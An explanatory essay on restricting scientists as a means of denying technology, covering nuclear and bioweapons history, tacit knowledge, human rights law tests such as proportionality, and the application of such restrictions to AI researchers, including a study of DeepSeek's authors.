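# Restrictions on scientists and researchers as a means of denying technology

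## What it means to deny a technology by restricting people

Technology denial is action by one or more states to stop others from acquiring a technology. Most of it targets goods. Governments refuse to export uranium, centrifuges or advanced computer chips, and sometimes intercept or destroy them. But a state can also target the people who know how to use those goods. It can close a physics course to students of one nationality, turn a researcher away at the border, restrict where a former weapons engineer works next, or keep its own experts from leaving the country. In the most extreme cases, it kills a rival's scientists. Most of these practices developed around nuclear weapons, and in the 2020s governments and analysts began to apply them to artificial intelligence.

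*A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (Goswami, 2026), a study from the Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru, lists aims of denial that range from permanent exclusion to a short delay that brings the other country to the bargaining table. It argues that a regime's success depends on which of these its makers wanted. Goswami is sceptical of most such regimes, which in Goswami's view work only where several countries jointly control the supply, the target cannot easily build its own version, and no other partner will help it. *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2023), from CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, describes three strategies of denial and a cooperative alternative, which addresses the demand for dangerous technology instead of its supply.

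### Objects and people

Governments usually restrict objects through export controls. *Export Controls*, from the US national laboratory PNNL, describes these as laws on the transfer of sensitive equipment, information and software to foreign countries, persons or entities. Because they cover information, these laws already limit to some extent how people can share what they know. The United States goes further with the *deemed export* rule. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's country.

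The line between restricting objects and restricting people is therefore blurred, but a workable test is to look at what the official has to decide. A restriction on people requires deciding whether someone may study, travel, take a job or go home, rather than whether an item may go to a particular buyer.

Inspectors can count centrifuges and customs officers can seize them, but nobody can confiscate a skill. People keep their skills after teaching them to others, and usually need them for civilian work as well. They can also change sides or refuse to build weapons. Restricting a person also affects parts of their life that have nothing to do with weapons.

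Goswami's conditions look hard to meet for scientific training. The nuclear export regime is the strongest example in the study because a group of cooperating suppliers controls most of what a bomb programme needs. Controls on biotechnology are much weaker because the materials and equipment have so many sources. Scientific training seems closer to biotechnology in this respect, since universities in dozens of countries teach nuclear physics and machine learning. The case for restricting people therefore has to rest on something they cannot get from lectures and textbooks.

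### Tacit knowledge

*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people learn by practice and personal contact and that written documents do not fully convey. The sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, define it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Explicit knowledge can be put in a document or a computer file. The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist in Britain, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell".

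Even the physicists who built the first atomic bomb underestimated how much engineering it would take. In The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi write that Eugene Wigner, later a Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems.

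Fogbank, a material used in the W76 warhead on US submar 
ines' Trident II missiles, illustrates the effect of losing such know-how. The United States made Fogbank in the 1980s, stopped production in the 1990s and then dismantled the production facility, except for a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US stockpile, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank, but no longer knew how to make it. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the investigative arm of Congress, the agency had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone with expertise in production had retired or left. The agency considered a substitute that was easier to make, but rejected it because it was confident it could make Fogbank again.

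In March 2007 the agency found problems in the final batches. A crash effort named "Code Blue" failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed a year, to September 2008. The overrun was $69 million: $22 million to fix the production problems, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant on standby.

Fogbank is imperfect evidence for tacit knowledge because the agency had lost its paperwork as well as its people, so nobody can tell how much of that year good notes would have saved. GAO also puts much of the blame on management. The new production plant opened about a year late, almost exactly as long as the whole programme was delayed.

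The early history of Lawrence Livermore, which the United States founded in 1952 as its second weapons laboratory, comes closer to separating documents from experience. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal of intelligence studies, recounts that Livermore's designers had access to all the explicit knowledge from Los Alamos. Their first two tests failed anyway, and one device did not even bring down the tower it stood on. (They had also insisted on novel designs and materials, which must account for part of the failure.)

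Both organisations eventually succeeded, and this is the most important point about denying tacit knowledge. Dennis concludes that a programme without such knowledge will probably fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, but that the lack is unlikely to stop it, and calls it a "show slower". The Soviet Union had plans of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs and still needed four years to build a nuclear industry and work out the missing know-how. One can read that as a success for secrecy or as proof of its limits. For Dennis, the benefit is extra time, during which diplomacy and economic pressure may work.

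Restricting people also becomes less effective as a technology ages. In the early days of PCR, the method for copying DNA that underlies genetic fingerprinting, each laboratory relied on a technician with "golden hands" who could make the reaction work. Now laboratories buy a machine. A restriction that makes sense while only a few people have a skill may make none ten years later, once manufacturers have built that skill into equipment.

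Some critics reject the whole approach. A contributor to Physics Today's *Constraining potential bomb builders* calls it "scientific apartheid" and argues that a blockade on knowledge fails because people produce knowledge as well as transport it. Scientists in poorer countries have the same foundations to build on and can work out what others refuse to teach them. This is a strong argument against hoping for permanent denial, but a weaker one against seeking a delay of five years, because rediscovery takes time, though how much varies greatly between technologies. A programme also needs more than expertise. Mathew Montiel, writing about missiles in 2025, names infrastructure and materials as the other gaps between knowing how a weapon works and being able to build one, and warns that all of these gaps are closing.

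### The measures, from mildest to harshest

The table ranks the measures by how much they usually take from the person.

| Measure | Who imposes it | On whom |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a course | The state of study, often through its universities | Foreign students of certain nationalities, most of whom know nothing sensitive yet |
| Refusing a visa | The state where the person wants to study or work | Foreign students and researchers, some of them already expert |
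| Limiting later work | The employer's state, by law or through the employment contract | Former staff of weapons laboratories and other sensitive employers, mostly its own citizens |
| Forbidding departure | The home state | Its own citizens with sensitive knowledge, sometimes their families too |
| Arrest | The home state, or an enemy or occupying power | Experts whom it suspects of passing on knowledge, or whose knowledge it wants for itself |
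| Killing | An enemy state | Scientists in a rival's weapons programme |

A few of these restrictions have names that recur in law and policy. A *knowledge embargo* is a legal ban on teaching or passing specified technical knowledge to a country, or to people who may carry it there. The most common way to carry one out is to close a course. A *post-employment restriction* limits where a person may work, travel or share knowledge after leaving a sensitive job. An *exit ban* is an order or permit system that a state uses to stop a person from leaving its territory.

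The ranking is rough. A lifelong exit ban can be harsher than a week in a cell, and closing a course, though mild for each student, can shut out thousands who would never have worked on weapons. It also matters whose citizens are restricted. Course closures and visa refusals affect foreigners, who have no vote in the country that turns them away. Limits on later work and departure mostly affect a state's own experts, whose skills it wants to keep.

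Harsher restrictions are also not reliably more effective. In 1955 the United States expelled Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at Caltech, after a false accusation of espionage. Qian later founded China's ballistic missile and space programmes. Rehman (2025) treats the expulsion as a textbook case of an exclusion that backfired in *The Battle for Brilliant Minds*, and it is hard to disagree, since it sent an expert to a rival country.

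For the top of the scale, the political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark, writing in Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, have collected nearly 100 instances of "scientist targeting" between 1944 and 2025, by at least four countries against nine national nuclear programmes. The total includes scientists whom a state captured, threatened or injured as well as those it killed, so it is not a count of deaths. One instance is from 1980, when Israel's intelligence service, Mossad, allegedly bombed the home and firm of the Italian engineer Mario Fiorelli as a warning to Europeans working on Iraq's nuclear project.

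### From German physicists to Chinese engineers

Jordan and Whitlark start their count in 1944 because that is when Allied and Soviet forces began racing each other to the scientists of Nazi Germany. They wanted to stop Hitler from getting a bomb and to gain the expertise for themselves. The United States was ready to kill to prevent a German bomb. Rehman recounts that in December 1944 the American agent Moe Berg took a pistol to a lecture by the physicist Werner Heisenberg in Zurich, with orders to shoot him if anything in the talk suggested that a German bomb was close. Nothing did, and Berg let him live. The Allies later found that Germany had been nowhere near a weapon, so killing Heisenberg would not have prevented one.

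Capture affected far more people. Under Operation Paperclip, the United States brought out more than 1,600 German technologists, who went on to work on American rockets and on chemical and biological weapons. In a single operation, Soviet troops put about 3,000 scientists, engineers and craftsmen on trains heading east, along with their families, and allowed no objections. By the late 1940s, hundreds of German scientists were working on the Soviet nuclear programme at a secret institute near Sukhumi, in Georgia. Denial and acquisition were hard to tell apart, since neither side could use the specialists the other had taken.

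Later states mostly restricted travel and teaching. Soviet citizens needed official permission to go abroad, and the authorities often refused it to people who had done secret work. In 2006 the UN Security Council called on all states to prevent specialised teaching of Iranians in subjects that could help Iran's sensitive nuclear activities. The measure lapsed after the 2015 nuclear agreement and came back with the other UN sanctions in September 2025. Since early 2026 China has restricted foreign travel by leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

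### Why AI raises the question again

Some argue that AI progress depends on people much as building the bomb did. In *Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2025) lists five inputs to that progress: chips and the computing power they provide, data, algorithms, energy and talent. Frazier writes that the United States guards all of these against foreign interference except talent, and wants to protect American experts from attack. But if a few hundred people are important enough to need protection, a rival also has reason to restrict them.

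Frazier's example is DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models surprised American competitors. About 200 researchers led its work, and research at the Hoover Institution found that roughly a quarter of them had spent time at US academic institutions. Frazier infers that the United States could have delayed DeepSeek by making it harder for those 50 or so people to return to China, but says explicitly that this is not an endorsement of the tactic.

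The inference is weak, because a stay at an American university does not show that a researcher learned the decisive skills there, or that the other 150 could not have managed without these 50. US officials would also have had to identify the right 50 before anyone knew that DeepSeek would matter. The pool of researchers the United States can restrict may also be shrinking. Rehman cites an estimate that Chinese universities now produce about half of the world's top AI researchers, compared with 18 percent for the United States. InternetUA relays a Bloomberg report that many of China's elite AI specialists emerged after the release of ChatGPT, mostly inside Chinese companies.

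Frazier concedes a further difference from the nuclear case. Nuclear weapons scientists typically work for a state on its weapons, whereas most AI researchers work for private companies on products that are partly or wholly commercial. A measure against AI researchers therefore affects a lot of ordinary work. Even so, some draft international AI agreements would cover researchers as well as chips, by requiring governments to monitor or ban certain kinds of research.

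### The rights at stake

Three rights recur in disputes over these measures. Freedom of movement includes the right to leave any country, even one's own, but not the right to enter a foreign one. Academic freedom is the freedom to study, teach, do research and publish without undue interference from the state. The right to life protects everyone against arbitrary killing, even in war, where the law of armed conflict largely determines which killings are arbitrary.

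States may limit movement and academic freedom for security reasons if the limits pass certain legal tests, the most demanding of which is proportionality. An exit ban directly restricts freedom of movement. A visa refusal usually does not, because the applicant had no right to enter, so a government can often impose a restriction on a foreign student with little explanation that it would have to justify in court if it imposed the same restriction on a citizen.

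## The tests a restriction on a scientist has to pass

Most of the legal tests for restricting a scientist come from two UN treaties of 1966. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects life, freedom of movement and equality before the law, among other things. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights protects education and scientific research. Each treaty has a committee of experts that monitors whether states comply and publishes "general comments" on how to interpret it.

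General comments are not binding. *Innovating in uncharted terrain*, by Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann, makes this point about the 2020 comment on science. That comment's influence therefore depends on whether states and courts accept it as a legitimate reading of the treaty. The treaties themselves bind only the states that have joined them. China has signed but never ratified the civil rights treaty, so a Chinese engineer cannot rely on it to fight an exit ban. The United States has signed but never ratified the treaty on economic and social rights, so a physicist in California cannot rely on it to defend a line of research. Both would have to rely on their own country's constitution and laws.

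### From the legal basis to the cost

Restrictions on freedom of movement face the most detailed tests. Under Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, everyone "shall be free to leave any country, including his own". A state may restrict this freedom only by law, and only where necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights and freedoms of others. The Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 27* (1999) breaks this rule into questions a judge can ask in order.

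Suppose an engineer left a uranium enrichment plant three years ago, and the government now refuses to let them fly to a conference abroad. The judge first asks what law authorizes the refusal. According to the Committee, the law itself must set the conditions with precise criteria and may not give officials "unfettered discretion". A published statute that bars people from travelling for a fixed period after they worked with specified designs could pass this test, but a statute that lets a ministry stop anyone whose departure might harm the state would fail. An unpublished instruction to the border police would also fail.

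The next test is whether the restriction has a permitted aim, which is usually the easiest test for a government to meet. Keeping enrichment know-how from a hostile state clearly falls under national security. Commercial advantage is not a permitted aim, so a government that wants to keep AI researchers at home to benefit its own companies would also have to show a threat to security.

The measure must also be able to achieve its aim, which lawyers call *suitability*. If the foreign state already has the design, or the engineer could explain it just as well in a video call, keeping them at home protects very little. This is where the difference between tacit and explicit knowledge becomes a legal argument. A travel ban makes more sense for someone whose skill only passes on through months of working side by side than for someone who knows a few facts that would fit in an email. (By the same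 reasoning, a three-day conference is a poor place to pass on a tacit skill.)

A suitable measure must also be, in the Committee's words, "the least intrusive instrument amongst those which might achieve the desired result". For the engineer, that could mean a security briefing, a duty to report foreign contacts, or a ban on travel to two or three named countries. The choice depends heavily on how the government describes the result it wants. If it insists on no risk at all, only the harshest measure will be enough. The main effect of restricting know-how is delay, as Dennis found for weapons programmes, so a judge could reasonably ask which milder measures would cause a similar delay.

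Finally, the judge weighs the harm to the person against the interest the state wants to protect. Missing one conference is a small harm, but the state would need a very serious threat to justify keeping someone apart from a spouse abroad for ten years. The Human Rights Committee adds that a restriction must not impair the essence of the right or reverse the relation between rule and exception. Requiring every physicist to get a permit to travel comes close to doing that. The Committee also lists burdens that officials may not think of as restrictions, such as requiring a supportive statement from the employer or stopping family members from travelling together.

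These four questions, on aim, suitability, milder means and burden, make up the *proportionality test*. Both the law and each decision made under it have to pass. One clear failure, according to the Human Rights Committee, is preventing someone from leaving a country "merely on the ground" that they hold state secrets. European judges have since ruled on this point as well. Restrictions on access to military zones could pass, because keeping people out of a sensitive place burdens them much less than stopping them from leaving a country.

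### Discrimination, reasons and appeal

A restriction can be proportionate for each person it affects and still be discriminatory. Article 26 of the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* guarantees everyone equal protection of the law, without discrimination on grounds such as race, religion, or "national or social origin". The Human Rights Committee calls restricting movement on such grounds a clear violation of the Covenant.

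Restrictions based on citizenship are harder to assess. Most measures against foreign scientists sort people by passport, and governments argue that this is different from sorting them by origin. The Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 15* (1986) starts from the rule that foreigners and citizens have the same rights, but it allows a state to treat categories of foreigners differently in matters of movement if it can justify this under Article 12. The 1999 comment likewise requires a justification under Article 12 for treating foreigners who are lawfully in the country differently from citizens. An official would be wise to assume that a distinction by nationality always needs evidence about the risk from the people affected, as well as about their government's conduct. Dutch judges struck down a measure against Iranian students as discriminatory.

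Under the 1999 comment, the authorities should also give reasons for a restriction and handle any proceedings quickly. Article 2 of the treaty requires an effective remedy for anyone whose rights a state has violated. Without reasons, the other tests are almost useless to the person affected. An engineer who receives a letter that mentions only "national security" knows the aim of the restriction, but cannot argue that the information is out of date, that a briefing would have been enough, or that the ministry has confused them with someone else.

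### Study and research

Neither treaty mentions academic freedom by name. The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, in *General Comment No. 13* (1999), treats it as part of the right to education in Article 13 of the economic and social rights treaty, because staff and students cannot enjoy that right without it. Farida Shaheed, the UN Special Rapporteur on the right to education, has proposed treating academic freedom as a separate human right, based on several provisions of international law. Besson (2026), in *The international law of academic freedom*, bases it on the human right to science instead, and regards it as a responsibility as well as a freedom. The legal basis could matter to a researcher at a private AI company, who neither teaches nor studies and would get little from a right that belongs to universities.

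The text is firmer on research itself. Article 15(3) obliges states to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 25 on science and economic, social and cultural rights* (2020) interprets this freedom as including working with colleagues in other countries and withdrawing from a project on grounds of conscience. It also gives states a core obligation not to restrict the movement of people, goods and knowledge in science any further than the treaty allows.

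Article 4 of the treaty allows limits if they are set by law, are compatible with the nature of the right, and promote "the general welfare in a democratic society". The committee adds a proportionality test much like the one for restrictions on movement. The state must choose the least restrictive means that would reasonably work, and the burden on the right should not outweigh the benefit. Limits on the content of research face a "strict burden of justification". If a contract restricts what scientists may publish, the state should ensure that the restriction is reasonable, proportionate and in the public interest. This standard affects what weapons laboratories and AI companies can ask of their staff.

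The drafters deliberately left national security out of Article 4, along with public order and morals. A government that closes a physics course for security reasons therefore has to argue that this serves the general welfare. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons surely does. It is much less obvious that keeping another country's chip industry five years behind promotes the welfare of anyone except the country that is ahead. Governments invoke security regardless, and some scholars now accept it as a ground because human rights law has developed since 1966.

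Advocates of stopping a dangerous line of research often appeal to the precautionary principle, which calls for action against unacceptable harm even before the science is certain. The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights applies this principle mainly to the use of scientific results. Limits on research itself still have to meet Article 4, so a government cannot justify them just by saying that nobody has ruled out a catastrophe. But the committee does urge states to make multilateral agreements against the most acute risks from technology, including weapons of mass destruction and autonomous weapons that use AI.

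Such an agreement would also have to pass the test. The closest parallel in the comment is drug control, where international conventions list substances as harmful and without medical value. The committee says this impairs research on some of those substances, including cannabis, which has uses in treating certain epilepsies. It treats a ban on such research as a limit that should meet Article 4. It also criticises some of the classifications as poorly supported and wants states to revise their policies regularly. Drafters of an AI agreement could conclude that a list of banned research needs supporting scientific evidence and a review date.

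### Leaving and entering

An exit ban has to pass all the tests described so far, but a visa refusal mostly does not, because foreigners generally have no right to enter a country. The Human Rights Committee says that each state may in principle decide whom to admit. A state may also set conditions on movement, residence and employment, so it could admit a physicist to work at only one laboratory.

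This asymmetry makes sense because a government that forbids departure closes every other country to a person, while one that refuses entry closes only its own. But the argument gets weaker as more countries refuse the same people. The right to leave includes the choice of a destination only if that country agrees to admit the person. If most countries with strong physics departments turn away students of one nationality, they can confine those students almost as effectively as an exit ban would, without any single refusal having to pass the stricter test.

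Some law still limits visa decisions. According to the Human Rights Committee, considerations of non-discrimination, the ban on inhuman treatment and respect for family life can protect a foreigner even at the border. A researcher whose spouse and children already live in the country therefore has a stronger claim than a single applicant with the same qualifications. Scientists can also invoke the economic and social rights treaty, whose committee wants states to facilitate researchers' travel in and out of their territory, though it is doubtful how much this helps an applicant who has never entered the country.

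Courts disagree on how closely to examine a refusal. American courts generally accept a reason that looks legitimate on its face. The European Union's Court of Justice also gives governments wide discretion to assess a threat, but expects a solid factual basis for the refusal. The difference is large in practice because an American court may never consider whether the measure works.

A foreign doctoral student who is already lawfully in the country is much better protected than an applicant for the same course. Anyone lawfully in the country has the same right to leave as a citizen, and Article 13 of the civil rights treaty regulates expulsion. Expulsion requires a decision in accordance with law. The foreigner must also have a chance to argue against the decision and have it reviewed, unless there are compelling reasons of national security. The Human Rights Committee concludes that each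 person must get a decision in their own case, which rules out expelling all students of one nationality together. Long-term residents may also be able to claim the country as their own, since the Committee does not limit "his own country" to the country of nationality.

### What a state may suspend in an emergency

A state can limit the right to leave at any time if the limit passes the tests. Under Article 4 of the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, it can also temporarily suspend some of its obligations, but only in a public emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". It must proclaim the emergency officially, notify the other parties to the treaty, and do no more than the situation strictly requires.

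| Right | Can a state limit it in normal times? | Can a state suspend it in an emergency? |
|---|---|---|
| To leave a country | Yes, if the limit passes the tests | Yes, as far as strictly required |
| To seek and share information | Yes, by law and where necessary | Yes, as far as strictly required |
| To study and do research (economic and social rights treaty) | Yes, for the general welfare | No, the treaty has no clause for it |
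| To equal treatment | Different treatment needs a justification | Only in part |
| To life | Only killings that are not arbitrary are lawful | No |

Freedom from torture and slavery, and freedom of thought, are also on the list of rights that no emergency can suspend.

Article 4 prohibits emergency measures that discriminate solely on the ground of race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin. It omits national origin, which Article 26 includes, so a government could argue that a declared emergency allows it to single out scientists from an enemy state. The Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29* (2001) weakens that argument by holding that some elements of non-discrimination cannot be suspended in any emergency, but it does not specify which.

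A technology race would rarely qualify as an emergency. The Committee says that not every disturbance or catastrophe counts, and that even in an armed conflict a state may suspend rights only to the extent that the life of the nation is under threat. A rival's laboratory that might succeed in several years is hard to describe as such a threat. In natural disasters and major industrial accidents, the Committee thinks the ordinary limits on movement are generally enough, so the state doesn't need to suspend any rights. It also says that people must keep an effective remedy throughout an emergency.

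The International Law Association, which has reviewed three decades of state practice, reports that states have taken emergency measures with or without declaring an emergency or notifying anyone. A government that has not proclaimed an emergency has not met the conditions for suspending rights, so a judge can apply the ordinary tests to its measure, whatever the government calls it.

### Why killing follows a different test

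Article 6 of the civil rights treaty prohibits arbitrary deprivation of life, but does not list aims for which a state may kill. The Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* interprets "arbitrary" to include injustice, unpredictability and lack of due process, necessity or proportionality. A killing must therefore still be proportionate, but the state cannot justify it by weighing it against national security in general. Outside armed conflict, the Committee accepts intentional killing only where it is strictly necessary to protect life from an imminent threat.

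If a scientist's work might give a hostile government a nuclear weapon in three years, the possible harm is so great that a simple comparison of harms could favor killing the scientist. Article 6 does not allow that comparison, because a threat three years away is not imminent and the state has time to try other things. The stricter rule also makes practical sense because a mistaken killing cannot be corrected, whereas a government that imposes a travel ban on the wrong engineer can lift it and pay compensation.

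In the same comment, the Human Rights Committee says that states must take all necessary measures to stop the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction, which supporters of harsher measures could cite. But those measures must comply with a state's international obligations, including the ban on arbitrary killing. The Committee also applies Article 6 when a state's military or other activities directly and foreseeably affect the lives of people abroad.

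### Do judges defer too much to national security?

Critics of proportionality doubt that it restrains governments much when they invoke security. The government knows things about the threat that the judge does not, and a judge who guesses wrong could help a hostile state get a weapon. Judges find it easier to accept the government's assessment, and once they do, almost any restriction looks proportionate. Some legal scholars object to the whole method. Tsakyrakis asked in the title of a 2009 article whether proportionality is an assault on human rights.

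The best evidence on these tests comes from the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments, unlike general comments, bind the states concerned. In *The ECtHR's suitability test in national security cases*, Jing (2023) examines how the court decides whether an interference with a right is suitable for the government's stated objective, and concludes that it applies this test consistently and predictably. Jing sorts the security cases into two models, one that prioritises human rights and one that prioritises national security, and compares how the court tests the measure and how intensely it scrutinises it under each. Jing's conclusion differs from that of critics, who have often accused the court of balancing rights against public interests without clarity or consistency.

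This answers the charge of inconsistency better than the charge of deference. A court can be predictable and still side with the government every time a certain kind of secret comes up, and a model that puts national security first somewhat supports the critics. But the court does not always defer. In *Lustig-Prean and Beckett v. the United Kingdom* (1999), one of the cases in Jing's study, the British government lost even though it defended its ban on gay people in the armed forces with an official assessment of the policy.

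The more convincing reply is that judges can defer to the government on one question without deferring on the rest. A judge may be unable to check how close a foreign programme is to a weapon, but can still read the statute, see whether it singles out one nationality, and find out whether universities in twenty other countries teach the course that the government wants to close. Whether a restriction is suitable and whether a milder one would work depend largely on facts that outsiders can establish, and restrictions on scientists look weakest on these two points. The critics are right about judges who accept the government's account of the threat and look no further, but the test allows judges to examine the other questions too.

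### The checklist

An official, a judge or an affected researcher can ask the following questions about any measure short of killing. When a state refuses a visa, its treaty obligations mainly concern discrimination and family life, and the other questions help to assess whether the refusal is good policy.

1. Does a published law set out precisely whom officials may restrict, and when?
2. Is the aim one that the treaty allows?
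3. Can the measure achieve that aim, given what this person knows and what the other country can get elsewhere?
4. Would a less intrusive measure achieve about as much?
5. Is the likely benefit worth the cost to the person and their family?
6. Does the measure single people out by origin or nationality, and if so, what evidence justifies that?
7. Can the person learn the reasons and get an independent review soon enough for it to matter?

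## Checking whether a capability depends on a few people

A restriction on a scientist can work only if the other side cannot easily get the same knowledge elsewhere. It makes sense to check this first, because a measure that achieves nothing cannot justify even a small hardship to the person. Suppose a weapons programme needs ten specialists in shaping explosives, and 2,000 people in the world have the skill. A government that stops 50 of them from travelling leaves the programme 1,950 to choose from. If 60 people have the skill, stopping 50 causes them the same hardship but leaves only ten, and some of those will refuse the job.

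A programme that cannot hire a specialist may instead train one, work from documents, buy a machine that does the job, or change the design to avoid needing the skill. A restriction can delay the programme only as long as the quickest of these takes. If training a replacement takes eight years but a good manual could teach a competent engineer the skill in one, the delay is a year at most. Visa refusals and the killing of Iranian scientists both rest on the assumption that certain people are hard to replace, a factual assumption that can be checked.

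### How rare weapons designers are

Nuclear weapons design is the best-studied case. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996) describes interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, including designers and specialists in computer modelling. MacKenzie and Spinardi conducted the interviews to find out whether designers still relied on unwritten knowledge. There was reason to doubt it by the late 1980s, because the work had become fairly routine and the laboratories had simulation programs of up to a million lines.

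Nuclear weapons designers said in interviews that even the best computer programs left out important physics, and that a prediction within 25 percent of the measured yield was pretty good. They made up for this with judgment, a feel for which parts of a simulation to trust and which small changes would matter. One had tried to put all of this into a classified textbook and failed. A physicist with a suitable background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to learn the job fully. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another counted about seventy.

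MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that some of the designers' testimony came out of a campaign against a ban on nuclear testing, and designers whose jobs are under threat have reason to call themselves irreplaceable. They also worked on very compact warheads with little margin for error, whereas a larger, cruder bomb tolerates more. Fifty is therefore an estimate of how many people could do the most demanding version of the job, and a state that wants its first bomb can manage with less.

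The count also covers only designers. Machinists and assembly workers had skills of their own, and factories asked the designers at Livermore 150 to 200 times a month for each weapon system whether a scratched or nicked part was still good enough. A government that restricted only the designers would miss much of the know-how.

### States that rebuilt the skill at home

Nuclear weapons spread to countries that had no access to experienced designers, so this knowledge does not pass only from one person to another. The dates below come from MacKenzie and Spinardi.

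| Country | Start of programme | First test | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | about 10 |

Britain had by far the best access to people. More than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, and they helped to write a manual from memory so that Britain could copy the American bomb. Britain still took longer than the Soviet Union, which had only the documents from Fuchs. None of the British veterans knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not attack, for example, because none of them had done that job. (Britain was also short of fissile material, and other government departments were reluctant to release skilled staff, so the comparison is not a clean test of know-how.)

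The table gives a rough upper limit on how long a lack of experienced people can delay a bomb program. Countries that had never built a bomb needed between three and about ten years for the whole task, including producing the uranium or plutonium, and the lack of experienced people can account for only part of that time.

Pakistan is a harder case for both sides. According to news reports that Dennis cites, China gave it bomb blueprints in 1982, along with enough enriched uranium for two bombs. This apparently did little to speed up the programme, because Pakistan's engineers still had to learn from experience how to build a bomb. They then gained that experience without anyone's permission.

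MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that the first tests outside the United States all seem to have worked, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of their argument. They give three reasons for caution. Scientists in a later programme know roughly how hard the task is, there may be simpler routes to a crude weapon, and much of the relevant skill also exists in civilian nuclear power and conventional arms manufacture. The third reason matters most for restrictions on people, because it expands the group to be restricted from a few dozen designers to a large part of two industries.

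Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes the Nth Country Experiment, in which Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design an atomic bomb from unclassified sources, and they succeeded. This is good evidence that restricting physicists cannot keep the design of a bomb secret, but we can learn little from it about building one. Los Alamos had the basic idea of the bomb in early 1943 and spent the next two years on detonators, explosive lenses and the metallurgy of plutonium.

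A single expert can still make a difference to a particular problem. In the 1930s Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, but other laboratories often could not get one to work without one of Lawrence's students. Even Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists in the country, brought in a Berkeley graduate to be safe. Much later, Iran appears to have hired a former Soviet weapons scientist, Vyacheslav Danilenko, to teach its engineers to make the electronics for fast detonators. Dennis, who recounts both cases, thinks Iran might have managed without help. Still, when a programme brings in an outside expert, that is some evidence of where it is having difficulty.

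### When the skill belongs to a team

The evidence on biological weapons suggests looking at organisations rather than individuals. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, studied past programmes, including the American and Soviet ones, and concluded that collecting the necessary information and expertise did not guarantee a weapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's longer book of the same name (2014) draws on archives and extensive interviews with former American and Soviet bioweapons scientists, and also covers smaller efforts, including those of Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

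These programmes rarely achieved what their sponsors expected, however much they spent. Part of the reason is that living organisms react to handling and behave unpredictably, so specialised experience matters more than it does with inert materials. But even programmes that employed experts often failed to use them well. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that American scientific progress never produced a reliable weapon and that the Soviet programme never integrated its parts. According to *Book review*, an essay on her book, she argues that the organisations neither kept their tacit knowledge nor shared it effectively.

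*Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former production plant in Kazakhstan, supports the same conclusion. Money, recipes and equipment were not enough, because workers had learned essential skills over years in the plant.

Restricting each person on a long list of "former weapons scientists" would therefore achieve less than a judge might infer from the list's length. A microbiologist who leaves such a plant takes knowledge of only one part of the process, and a new employer who lacks the other parts may get little from it. Colleagues who leave together are a greater danger, so the case for restricting them is stronger. However, these findings come from secretive and often badly run programmes. A competent organisation might need far fewer veterans, and biologists keep automating difficult techniques, as they did with PCR.

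### The people behind DeepSeek

For AI, the most detailed evidence on who has the skills concerns DeepSeek. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a public research catalogue, to trace the careers of every researcher they could find who was credited on the company's first five papers. They repeated this for the Hoover Institution in June 2026, after two more papers.

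| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| At a US institution at some point | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Authors of every paper | 31 | 31 |

Frazier uses the earlier figures to suggest that the United States could have delayed DeepSeek by keeping about 50 researchers from going home, but the details weaken this suggestion. Of the 49 authors with American ties, 15 still had a US affiliation in 2025, so at most 34 had left. Thirty-one of the 49 had spent only one year in the country. The 49 had been at 65 institutions in 26 states, with no more than three at any one institution, so no university could have noticed a pattern.

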